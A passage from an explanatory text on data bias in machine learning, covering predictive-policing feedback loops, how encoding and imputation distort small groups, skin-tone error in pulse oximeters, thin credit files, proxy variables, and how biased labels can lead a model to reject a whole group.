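The second policy widens the gap even though crime is equal, because B gets no patrols and so no new records. This policy is closer to PredPol, which Ensign and colleagues describe as sending officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime.

Chance matters too. Ensign and colleagues show that with proportional patrols and equal crime, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the initial numbers of records. With 60 and 40 records, the share averages 60% and typically falls within about five percentage points of that. With six and four, the average is the same but the typical spread is about 15 points, so a few early discoveries can permanently set the pattern. If old records also expire, the share never settles between 0% and 100%. One district eventually loses its last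 record by chance and gets no more patrols.

### When the districts differ

If police allocate patrols in proportion to recorded crime and residents report nothing, every patrol eventually goes to one district, even when the districts' crime rates differ only slightly. In Ensign and colleagues' example, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them, even if A had more records at the start.

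That long-run result can take an extremely long time to appear. With 100 patrols a day and initial records of 60 and 40, B would take about 650 days on average to catch up with A, and about 30 billion years to reach 90% of the patrols, because each new record counts for less as the old ones pile up. If 1% of the records expired each day, B would reach 90% in about seven years. A larger difference in crime also shortens the time. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and let 1% of the records expire daily. The first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

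Reports from residents greatly reduce the problem in this model, because they come from both districts wherever the officers go. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, and both follow the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. For the districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the error is only about one percentage point. However, when Ensign and colleagues replaced the simple model with PredPol's algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

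Reports can also be biased. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but residents of A report six crimes a day and residents of B, who trust the police less, report three. With the 100 patrols from before, A's share of the records will approach two-thirds. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated this for Bogotá, using surveys of how often victims in each district report crimes. Two different models both predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the actual crime rate.

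### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. The force would ignore 90% of the discoveries in a district that gets 90% of the patrols, and 10% in a district that gets 10%. In the example with equal crime, patrols find six crimes in A and four in B on the first day. The force keeps 40% of A's and 60% of B's, or 2.4 from each. The original gap of 20 records remains, but it becomes a smaller share of the total as equal numbers arrive from both districts. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where officers went.

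The force can apply this filter without changing the prediction software. When Ensign and colleagues used it with PredPol in a year-long simulation, the predictions were still noisy, but they stayed around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it.

The correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers in A stop more people and so record a crime on 20% of their patrols, and officers in B on 10%, the corrected records will show twice as much crime in A. Filtering compensates for how often officers visit a district, but not for how they behave there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't reflect the true rates.

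### Comparisons with ordinary policing

Biased software may be no worse than the methods it replaces. PredPol's founders ran a trial in Los Angeles and, according to The Markup, found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial didn't examine how patrols would concentrate after long use. One would also expect similar shares if the software and the analysts had the same bias.

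Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older method that sends officers where past crimes cluster. They ran eight versions of the simulation, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven versions and had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. By the last day, however, hot-spot mapping based on a year of records detected the most crime in six of the eight.

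The researchers conclude that PredPol is fairer at first but amplifies bias faster, so it could become worse over a longer period. Their results on speed are mixed, because in most versions of the simulation the gap in police presence changed fastest under hot-spot mapping that used only the last month's records. When the simulation included all types of crime, both methods tended to send more officers to White neighbourhoods, so the loop doesn't always disadvantage the group that police have historically targeted.

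The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as the crimes that happened. If police had missed more crime in some neighbourhoods than in others, the simulated city would lack those crimes too, and neither method's failure to find them would count as an error.

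## Recording people as categories, measurements and missing values

Past decisions affect a table's inputs as well as its labels. Data encoding records each person as a row of values. Someone picks a category for the person's race, an instrument supplies a number, and a cell stays blank where nobody recorded anything. These rows can describe people from some groups less accurately than others, even when the target variable is sound and nobody is missing from the data.

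### Who defines the categories

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied patient records from more than 1,000 American primary care practices. The practices recorded race in many ways, sometimes as free text. To compare the entries, the researchers mapped them all to categories that the federal Office of Management and Budget set in 1997: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, White, multiracial, other and Hispanic. The 1997 standard counted people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White, and the government added a category for them only in 2024. Nobody can use data coded to the older standard to measure how well a model works for them. Sex columns have the same problem. UCI Adult allows only male and female, so it can't be used to find out how a model treats people who are neither.

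Adebamowo and colleagues use the term "descriptor sedimentation" for the process in which officials choose categories to meet immediate needs, data systems preserve them, and later users treat them as natural. A race column can also keep its name while its meaning shifts between social identity, administrative class and supposed biological trait.

Analysts often merge small groups to get enough records. To estimate how common diseases were, Gosciak and colleagues combined Asian patients (2.69% of the total) with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders (0.52%), so about five in six people in the merged group are Asian. If a disease affected 10% of the Asian patients and 25% of the Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, the merged rate would be 12.4%, which would hide the serious problem in the smaller group. A category called "other" is worse, because it combines people who may have nothing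 in common besides belonging to small groups.

Merging categories doesn't explain every disparity, though. In the classroom exercise that Black and colleagues described, one team examined a child welfare tool that recorded race only as White, Black or other. The students suggested that these coarse categories caused the tool's harm to Black communities. Black and colleagues saw no plausible way they could. Black people had their own category, so the coding could hide only the treatment of people recorded as "other".

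### What encoding does to a small group

Many algorithms accept only numbers, so developers must convert categories into numbers. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates two common methods with five people from the COMPAS data on American defendants. The last column of the table adds a correction, explained below.

| Recorded ethnicity | Label | One-hot encoding | Target encoding | Smoothed target encoding |
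|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Caucasian | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Caucasian | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Caucasian | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Hispanic | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.32 |

One-hot encoding creates a column for each category and puts a 1 in the column that applies. This avoids the order that numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would impose. But the algorithm has to learn the effect of each column separately, and here it would learn the effect of being Hispanic from one person. A category that never appeared in the training data has no column.

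Target encoding replaces each category with the average label of its members. One of the three Caucasian people has a label of 1, so all three get 0.33. The African-American and Hispanic people are each alone in their category, so each gets their own label as an input. A model trained on this table could appear to predict their outcomes perfectly from ethnicity, but only because the encoded values are their labels. It would then treat every later Hispanic defendant like the one in the table.

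The problem is smaller for larger groups. If the true rate of the outcome in a group is p, the average label of n members has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When the true rate is 30%, the encoded value is typically off by about 23 percentage points with four members and about 2 points with 400.

Developers can reduce these errors by smoothing, which moves each group's value towards the average for the whole table:

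value = λ × (group average) + (1 − λ) × (overall average)

The weight λ rises with n, the number of people in the group. The table above uses λ = n/(n + 4), and its overall average is 0.4. The lone African-American person therefore gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. Smoothing also makes a small group that really is different look closer to the average than it is. With these settings, a group of four with a true rate of 0.8 would get a value of 0.6.

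Mougan and colleagues distinguish reducible bias, which comes from unstable values for small groups, from irreducible bias, which comes from differences between groups and remains however much data there is. Representation bias causes the reducible kind. Historical bias and label bias can both cause the irreducible kind, because target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome recorded for it. If a lender's clerks wrongly list women as late payers, the encoded value for "woman" will include that error.

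Even when group rates are measured perfectly, a model that uses them can treat the groups very differently. Mougan and colleagues consider a model whose only feature is the encoded group. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B repay their loans, and the groups are the same size. The most accurate model predicts that everyone in A will repay and nobody in B will, and it is wrong 45% of the time. Predicting repayment for everyone would treat the groups alike but be wrong 50% of the time. Real models have other features that distinguish people within a group, so the trade-off is usually less extreme.

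In experiments on two real datasets, Mougan and colleagues compared both encodings with leaving the protected attribute out. They found that either smoothing the encoded values or adding random noise to them during training could deal with the unfairness from target encoding, with little loss of accuracy. They also tested joining several attributes, such as ethnicity and sex, into one, which is a common way to improve accuracy. This splits the data into smaller groups and can make discrimination worse, but a suitably smoothed target encoding kept the gain in accuracy without worsening discrimination.

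### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and calculates the percentage from the ratio in which the two are absorbed, which depends on how much of the haemoglobin carries oxygen. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes experiments on live pigs in which pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. On pigmented skin, the device's reading therefore changes less than it should as oxygen falls.

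Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured the effect in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five devices that the National Health Service had given people to use at home during the Covid-19 pandemic, and compared 11,018 readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood. They measured each patient's skin tone with an optical instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity as a proxy.

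On average, the pulse oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. The health service had told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or below. When the arterial oxygen level was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common on darker skin.

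A small average error can cause many missed cases because the advice depends on a cut-off. Suppose patients have a true level of 91%, and the device's readings typically vary by two points between measurements. If the readings average 92% on lighter skin, about 16% of them will be above the 94% cut-off. If they average 93.5% on darker skin, about 40% will be.

These patients were critically ill and on ventilators, so the error rates may not apply to people at home. Hospital devices have shown a similar pattern. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study of patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%. Among them, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had a true oxygen level below 88%.

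A model that uses oximeter readings to decide who needs urgent care will tend to underestimate illness in people with dark skin, and more of the same readings won't fix this. If the data also included skin tone and true oxygen levels from blood tests, the model could learn to correct the average error but not the random variation. If the labels instead came from doctors who relied on the oximeter, they would share the readings' error, and tests of the model might not reveal it.

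Too few examples in one dataset can also cause measurement bias in another. Manufacturers work out how to convert light absorption into an oxygen level by testing volunteers. If few of those volunteers have dark skin, the conversion will fit lighter skin better, and the error will enter every hospital record the device produces. These studies don't show how much of the measured error came from having too few volunteers with dark skin.

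The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about the problem in 2021. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing new devices on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter from each of three bands of skin tone and none who helped calibrate the device. The FDA's advisers had concluded that other factors, such as poor circulation, explain some of the differences in performance, so the agency also asks for data on those factors in the draft. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that the FDA also wanted makers of devices already on sale to check them for unequal performance.

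The recommendations are not binding, and the draft is still not final. Finishing it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means the FDA plans to publish it only if resources allow (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Thin credit files

A credit file contains many values for someone who has had several loans over many years, but few for someone who has had one credit card. Lenders call the second kind a thin file. Someone with a thin file still has a row in the data, so counting rows wouldn't reveal a shortage, but the row contains little information for predicting repayment.

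In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used a panel of credit records for 50 million people to measure the consequences for American mortgage applicants. Refused applicants had no new mortgage to repay, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years.

They compared how well a widely used credit score predicted these defaults. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The score's AUC was 7% lower for racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

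To find out why, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, 22.9% of whom belonged to minorities. They gave both groups equal weight in training, in case the algorithm fit minority applicants poorly because they were outnumbered, and they trained separate models in case the groups needed different formulas. Neither made much difference. The formulas for the two groups were similar, but the data in minority applicants' files was less informative.

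The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a past serious default. The score was also worse at distinguishing between people with such a default. Differences of this kind accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minorities and 53% of the gap for people on low incomes.

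The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Adding records from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable earnings, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file.

They also modeled lenders' decisions to estimate how much this noise affects who gets a mortgage. They estimated that the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, and that making the scores equally precise would reduce the disparity in approval rates by up to half, even if the groups' actual risks of default stayed the same. This estimate is separate from the 46% above, which concerns the accuracy of the scores, and it relies on assumptions about how lenders decide and how risk varies between people.

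Noise affects approvals because a sensible lender gives less weight to an unreliable score and more to what it knows about applicants in general. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender estimates each applicant's quality as

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average

where w = V/(V + N). Here V is how much applicants really vary, and N is the variance of the noise in the score.

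Suppose applicants average 50 points with V = 100, and the lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 60. Two people each score 70. One has a thick file with a typical error of 5 points, so N is 25, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 66. The other has a thin file with an error 2.2 times as large, so N is 121, w is about 0.45 and the estimate is 59. The lender approves the first and refuses the second, although it has the same opinion of the average applicant in both cases. (If the cut-off were below the average, noise would have the opposite effect and help weak applicants get approved.)

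Refusing someone a mortgage helps keep their credit file thin, because a person who never gets a mortgage can't build up a record of paying one. Discrimination in lending can leave a group with fewer rows in the data and less information in each one. Collecting more thin files adds rows, but lenders would still need more information about each person.

### Race recorded late

Missing demographic data makes disparities harder to measure. Gosciak and colleagues studied 5.3 million patients whose race was eventually recorded, excluding about 900,000 whose race was never recorded or whose entries they couldn't interpret. For over 73% of the 5.3 million, race was recorded after the first opportunity to report it, and for more than half it was recorded at least 60 days late.

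Patients whose race data arrived late were older, visited the doctor more often and were more likely to be ill. Anyone who calculated disease rates by race before that data arrived would have left out many of the sickest people.

To measure the error, Gosciak and colleagues took about 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and held their health records fixed. Immediately after the quarter ended, the data included race for only 59% of them. The researchers compared rates calculated then with those calculated once race was known for everyone. Across six health measures and five racial groups, the early rates were off by an average of 2.15 percentage points. The early figure for the share of Hispanic patients who had received a common diabetes test was 5.56 points too low.

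These errors can hide a disparity entirely if they differ between groups. In Arkansas, the early figures showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and the merged Asian and Pacific Islander group, but more complete data showed a gap of more than five points. Errors were often larger for individual practices, where 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points.

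### Filling gaps and deleting rows

Developers usually delete incomplete rows or fill each gap with an estimate, a method called imputation. Both approaches can change how a group appears in the data.

Deleting incomplete rows removes more people from groups with less complete records. In the 2018 data, it would have removed 41% of patients. Automatically removing outliers can affect groups even more unevenly. Suppose a measurement averages 50 among 950 people from a majority and 75 among 50 people from a minority, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group. A common cleaning rule deletes any value more than three standard deviations from the overall mean. Here, it would delete values above about 73, removing about 31 of the 50 minority members and almost nobody from the majority, even if every measurement was correct.

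Imputation keeps the rows but can put wrong values in them. Suppose the average income in a table is $50,000, a minority earns $30,000 on average, and 40% of the minority's incomes are missing. Filling those gaps with the overall average raises the minority's apparent average income to $38,000. The table then understates the real inequality, and a lender that uses it may offer some people loans they can't afford.

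Research is mixed on whether imputation widens or narrows gaps. Gosciak and colleagues cite Fernando and colleagues, who found that imputing missing values could reduce bias, and Jeanselme and colleagues, who found that no single method works best for every cause of missing data. They also cite Akpinar and colleagues, who found that disparities tended to worsen when records were more complete for people who deal with an institution more often. A developer therefore needs to know why values are missing before choosing how to fill them, and often can't tell from the table alone.

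Gosciak and colleagues tested a standard method for filling in patients' missing race. It uses first name, surname and address to estimate the probability that a patient belongs to each racial group, then counts the patient partly towards each. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 93.6 at identifying Hispanic patients but only 67.5 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The method didn't reliably correct the disease rates, and often overestimated them for minorities.

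Good guesses about individuals can still distort a small group's figures. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 White patients, 30% of whom have a disease, and 50 American Indian patients, 20% of whom have it. The method gives each White patient a 1% chance of being American Indian, and each American Indian patient a 40% chance. The White patients then contribute the equivalent of ten people to the American Indian total, and the American Indian patients contribute 20. The estimated disease rate for American Indians is 23% instead of 20%, because White patients make up a third of that total.

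### How an address comes to carry race

Names and addresses can reveal race even when nobody has recorded it. Addresses can do so partly because of housing policy. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans in particular neighbourhoods, is named after maps from the 1930s on which US government appraisers marked in red the areas they considered riskiest. The appraisers counted the presence of Black residents against an area. Private agreements not to sell homes to Black buyers also kept neighbourhoods segregated.

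Suppose a town has 500 Black and 500 White residents, with 400 of the Black residents living in the east and 400 of the White residents in the west. Someone who knows only which side a person lives on can guess that person's race correctly 80% of the time. If both groups were spread evenly across the town, the guess would be right half the time. Segregation therefore turns an otherwise neutral fact, where a person lives, into a proxy for race.

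Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose two groups are the same size, and three features are each twice as common in the first group as in the second. If the features are unrelated within each group, someone who has all three is eight times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second, a probability of 89%. This is why deleting the race column doesn't stop a model from treating racial groups differently.

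Details other than where people live can also act as proxies. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) examined hospital records in which White patients were more likely than equally ill Black patients to arrive by ambulance. An older language model tended to rate patients as more urgent when its input included added text about their arrival by ambulance. The evidence is weak, because the test used only 220 records and the added text also included the patient's struggle to find transport.

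Developers can test how much a table reveals about a protected attribute by trying to predict it:

1. Remove the original target variable and make the protected attribute the label.
2. Train a model to predict it from the remaining features.
3. Calculate the model's AUC on people left out of training. A value near 0.5 means that the model found almost no information about the attribute, and a value near 1 means that it can recover the attribute almost completely.
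4. Repeat the test without particular features to see which ones carry the information.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because it depends on how large each group is. A low AUC also doesn't prove that the attribute is unrecoverable, because a more flexible model might find patterns that the first one missed. When Blattner and Nelson tried to predict minority status from credit data, machine learning models did better than a simpler formula. They also cite earlier research finding that the variables in typical credit scores do not act as proxies for race, so race is easier to predict from some tables than from others. The test needs reliable data on the attribute for at least some people, which many organisations don't have.

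### What it costs to remove a proxy

A feature can be correlated with race and still be useful for another reason. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, suggests a way to tell whether a feature is useful only as a proxy, using an invented bank whose divorced customers default more often. The bank doesn't record marital status, but its model finds that a change of surname and the number of joint accounts predict default equally well. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, those two features no longer predict anything, because they were useful only as proxies for divorce. Income, by contrast, would probably still help predict repayment after a lender added race to the model, because people need money to repay.

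Fagan argues that developers should remove proxies whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. When it does, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could limit how strongly a model's features may stand in for a protected attribute, which would rule out some proxies when the loss of accuracy is small.

Removing an informative feature can also increase the influence of the remaining proxies. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for loans, and every neighbourhood is completely segregated. Because of past discrimination, 70 of the White applicants but only 40 of the Black applicants have high incomes. In both groups, 90% of people with high incomes and 50% of people with low incomes would repay. The lender approves anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying.

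| Features in the model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Income and address | 70 | 40 |
| Address only | 100 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When the model includes income, addresses don't improve its estimates, and everyone with a high income gets a loan. A developer might delete income because it is correlated with race. The model would then rely on addresses and estimate a 78% chance of repayment in White neighbourhoods and 66% in Black ones. The 40 Black applicants with high incomes would lose their loans because of where they live, and 30 White applicants with low incomes would gain them. Deleting addresses as well would treat the groups equally, but the model would estimate a 72% chance for everyone, so nobody would get a loan.

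Black and colleagues describe a real search for a fairer set of features. In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed to an investigation after the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, raised concerns about its use of educational information, such as which college an applicant had attended. The law firm Relman Colfax found a legally relevant difference between the approval rates of Black and White applicants. Under US law, a lender may have to replace a model that produces such a difference if another model would serve its business equally well with less effect on the disadvantaged group.

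The investigators trained models on different combinations of features and compared the results. They used race to evaluate the models but not to train them, because they worried that training on it might itself break the law. They found a less discriminatory model, but it performed somewhat worse than the original. Relman Colfax considered the difference small enough to treat the two as equivalent, although the law on this is unsettled. Upstart had already updated its model by the time the search ended.

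## How skewed data produces wrong predictions

Collecting more records can make up for a shortage of examples from a group, but not for biased labels. Simple mathematics shows why, and how much bias makes a model reject an entire group.

### How error falls as records are added

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for a model's average error on a group:

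error ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, and n is the number in the whole dataset. The term with n_g is error that only the group's own records can reduce, while the term with n is error that records from any group can reduce. σ² and τ² set the size of these two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink. The constant δ is the error that remains however much data there is.

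Suppose pay rises with experience at the same rate in two groups, but people in one group start on lower salaries. Records from both groups help estimate the rate, but only a group's own records help estimate its starting salary.

The table below shows an invented case in which σ² and τ² are 1, p and q are 0.5, and δ is 5%. The dataset starts with 10,000 records, 100 of them from a minority.

| Change to the dataset | Group-specific error | Shared error | Floor | Minority's total error |
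|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 300 more majority records | 10% | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 300 more minority records | 5% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 9,900 more minority records | 1% | 0.7% | 5% | 6.7% |

Adding 300 minority records cuts the minority's error rate by five percentage points, while adding 300 majority records has almost no effect on it. The next 9,600 minority records cut it by only about four more points, and no number of them would bring it below 5%.

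Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five real datasets and got widely varying results. In a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, p was 0.47 for animals, so quadrupling the number of animal pictures would cut the group-specific error by about half. For women in UCI Adult, p was 0.018, so quadrupling the number of records would cut it by only about 2.5%. Different combinations of values can fit the same data about equally well, so they warn against taking any one estimate literally. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also found such fits unstable, and some groups in its experiments gained nothing from a larger share of the data.

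Adding records from other groups can make predictions worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. One of the five datasets combined images of skin lesions from several studies. Of its 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out, the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Choosing the mix of groups

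Developers who can collect only a fixed number of records have to decide how many should come from each group. Rolf and colleagues show that, to get the lowest average error across the whole population, developers should usually give a small group a larger share of the data than it has of the population.

The reason is that an extra record is worth more to a group that has few. Under the formula, one more record reduces a group's error by an amount proportional to σ²·n_g^(−p−1), and the reduction counts in proportion to the group's share of the population, γ_g. The average error is lowest when an extra record would bring the same benefit in every group, which happens when

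n_g is proportional to (γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If a minority makes up 10% of the population, both groups have a σ² of 1, and p is 0.5, the minority should supply about 19% of the records. In a dataset of 10,000, raising the minority's share from 10% to 19% cuts its group-specific error from 3.2% to 2.3%, while the majority's rises from 1.05% to 1.11%. The average error for the whole population falls only slightly, from 1.26% to 1.23%.

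Rolf and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the mix of groups while keeping the dataset size fixed. Over a wide middle range of mixes, the average error stayed nearly level while the errors of individual groups changed considerably. In the photograph dataset, the average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures. A developer can therefore often reduce a small group's errors by increasing its share of the data, with little loss of overall accuracy, but a report that gives only overall accuracy won't show the improvement.

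Predicting the best mix in advance is harder. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, to choose the mix for a larger set. On average, this gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than either splitting the new reviews equally or matching the population. But when they repeated this ten times to plan a set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

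### What reweighting can replace

Developers who can't collect more data can give a small group's records extra weight in training. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of the data, each of its records counts ten times. Another method, group distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model to reduce error for the group that currently has the highest error.

In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, reweighting and the method that targets the worst-served group both helped most when a group made up a very small share of the data, and they helped less as that share grew. On the two image datasets, the method that targets the worst-served group reduced group errors more than reweighting did. Reweighting had little effect on two of the other three datasets and made predictions worse on the third, which contained book reviews. The composition of the data affected performance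 more consistently than either method did.

Reweighting a small group's data does not make estimates about that group more precise, because it adds no information. Suppose 30% of a group has some outcome. An estimate of that rate from 100 people is typically off by about 4.6 percentage points, and one from 1,000 people by about 1.4. Counting each of the 100 people ten times gives the group the influence of 1,000 people, but the estimate is still typically off by about 4.6 points.

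### Where the missing records lie

Rolf and colleagues' formula depends on how many records a group has, but prediction errors also depend on which records are missing. In the cat experiment that Shahbazi and colleagues describe, the gap that caused serious errors lay on the decision boundary, the line where the correct answer changes from "cat" to "background". The harmless gap was surrounded by points that all had the same label.

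Similarly, if nearly everyone who earns over $200,000 repays, a lender's model can predict repayment for high earners from a minority group even if it has no records of such people. It needs records of people whose incomes are near the point where repayment becomes doubtful, especially if that point differs between groups. Shahbazi and colleagues also observe that when a model predicts a quantity such as a price, gaps in the data matter most where that quantity fluctuates.

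A coverage threshold can't detect a shortage of minority records near the decision boundary. A dataset with 1,000 records from a minority may have almost none near the boundary, while 100 records may be enough if they are well placed.

### How biased records reverse a prediction

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models what happens when the records of a disadvantaged group are systematically wrong. The model is general, but it is easier to follow with lending as an example.

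Even the best possible rule for deciding which loan applicants to accept, given the available features, makes mistakes. Some of the applicants it accepts (the "promising" ones) would default, and some of those it rejects (the "unpromising" ones) would repay. Blum and Stangl assume that the chance of such a mistake, η, is the same for everyone. If η is 1/3, then 200 of every 300 promising applicants would repay and 100 would default, while 100 of every 300 unpromising applicants would repay and 200 would default.

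Blum and Stangl then corrupt the disadvantaged group's data in two ways. In what they call under-representation bias, each person who repaid stays in the data with probability β. This could happen if the group's most reliable borrowers tended to use a different lender. In labelling bias, everyone stays in the data, but each person who repaid is recorded as a defaulter with probability ν.

The learning algorithm chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on the recorded data. It will therefore accept the group's promising applicants only if recorded repayers outnumber recorded defaulters among them. When some repayers are missing, this requires

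200β > 100, so β > 1/2

When clerks mislabel some repayers, each mistake removes a repayer from the count and adds a defaulter, so the condition is

200(1 − ν) > 100 + 200ν, so ν < 1/4

If the data retain fewer than half of the group's repayers, or if clerks mislabel more than a quarter of them, the algorithm rejects the promising applicants. It was already rejecting the unpromising ones, and both kinds of bias make them look even worse. So it rejects the whole group, although two-thirds of the promising applicants would repay.

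For other values of η, the same reasoning gives thresholds of β = η/(1 − η) and ν = (1 − 2η)/(2(1 − η)).

| η, the best rule's error rate | Share of repayers the data must retain | Share of repayers clerks can mislabel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any share above zero | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 44% |
| 20% | 25% | 38% |
| 33% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% | 17% |

When an outcome is harder to predict, less bias is enough to reverse the decision. If outcomes were perfectly predictable, even a severe loss of repayers from the data would do no harm, because no promising applicant would ever default. Many decisions about people concern outcomes that are hard to predict, so they are more vulnerable to bias.

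Real applicants don't fall neatly into two types. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, work out how the same biases affect someone whose true chance of repaying is s:

recorded chance = (1 − ν)s / (s + c(1 − s))

Here c is the share of the group's defaulters that stay in the data divided by the share of its repayers that do. If half the repayers are missing, c is 2, and a true repayment chance of 67% becomes a recorded chance of 50%. Mislabelling a quarter of the repayers as defaulters would also turn 67% into 50%. A lender that accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying would then require a true chance of at least 67% from this group. It would still accept the group's strongest applicants but turn down people with a true chance of 60%, while accepting equally reliable people from the other group. The model still ranks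 people within the group correctly, so checking that ranking would not reveal the problem.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Neither threshold depends on the number of records. In a sample a hundred times larger, with 20,000 promising applicants who repaid and 10,000 who defaulted, keeping 40% of the repayers leaves 8,000 repayers and 10,000 defaulters, the same ratio as the 80 and 100 in the smaller sample.

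When the data are biased, a larger sample makes the wrong decision more likely. The table gives the chance that recorded defaulters outnumber recorded repayers among the group's promising applicants, which leads the algorithm to reject them. The biased sample retains only 40% of the repayers. Its figures would be the same if clerks had instead recorded a third of the repayers as defaulters, since either way about 44% of the recorded outcomes are repayments.

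| Records of promising applicants | Chance of rejection with an unbiased sample | Chance of rejection with a biased sample |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5% | 69% |
| 101 | Under 0.1% | 87% |
| 1,001 | Practically zero | Over 99.9% |

With an unbiased sample, the danger is that a few unlucky records give the wrong impression, and more data removes it. With a biased sample, the algorithm sometimes makes the right decision by luck when it has few records, and more data removes that luck too. (In its experiments, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found that label bias harmed fairness considerably more than under-representation did.)

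Blum and Stangl's "under-representation bias" removes people who repaid from a group's records and keeps those who defaulted, making the group look less reliable. If it removed both at the same rate, repayers would still outnumber defaulters by two to one among promising applicants, and the only problem would be a shortage of records.

### When the model can tell the groups apart

These thresholds assume that the model can treat the disadvantaged group separately. Suppose 400 of 600 promising majority applicants repaid their loans, as did 100 of 150 promising minority applicants. Clerks mislabel half of the minority repayers as defaulters, so the minority records show 50 repayments and 100 defaults. A model that can identify minority applicants will reject the promising ones. If it can't distinguish the groups, it will learn from the combined records of 450 repayments and 300 defaults, and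 accept all promising applicants.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) similarly concludes that a model that predicts a biased label perfectly is likely to inherit more of the label's bias the more its inputs reveal about group membership, directly or through proxies.

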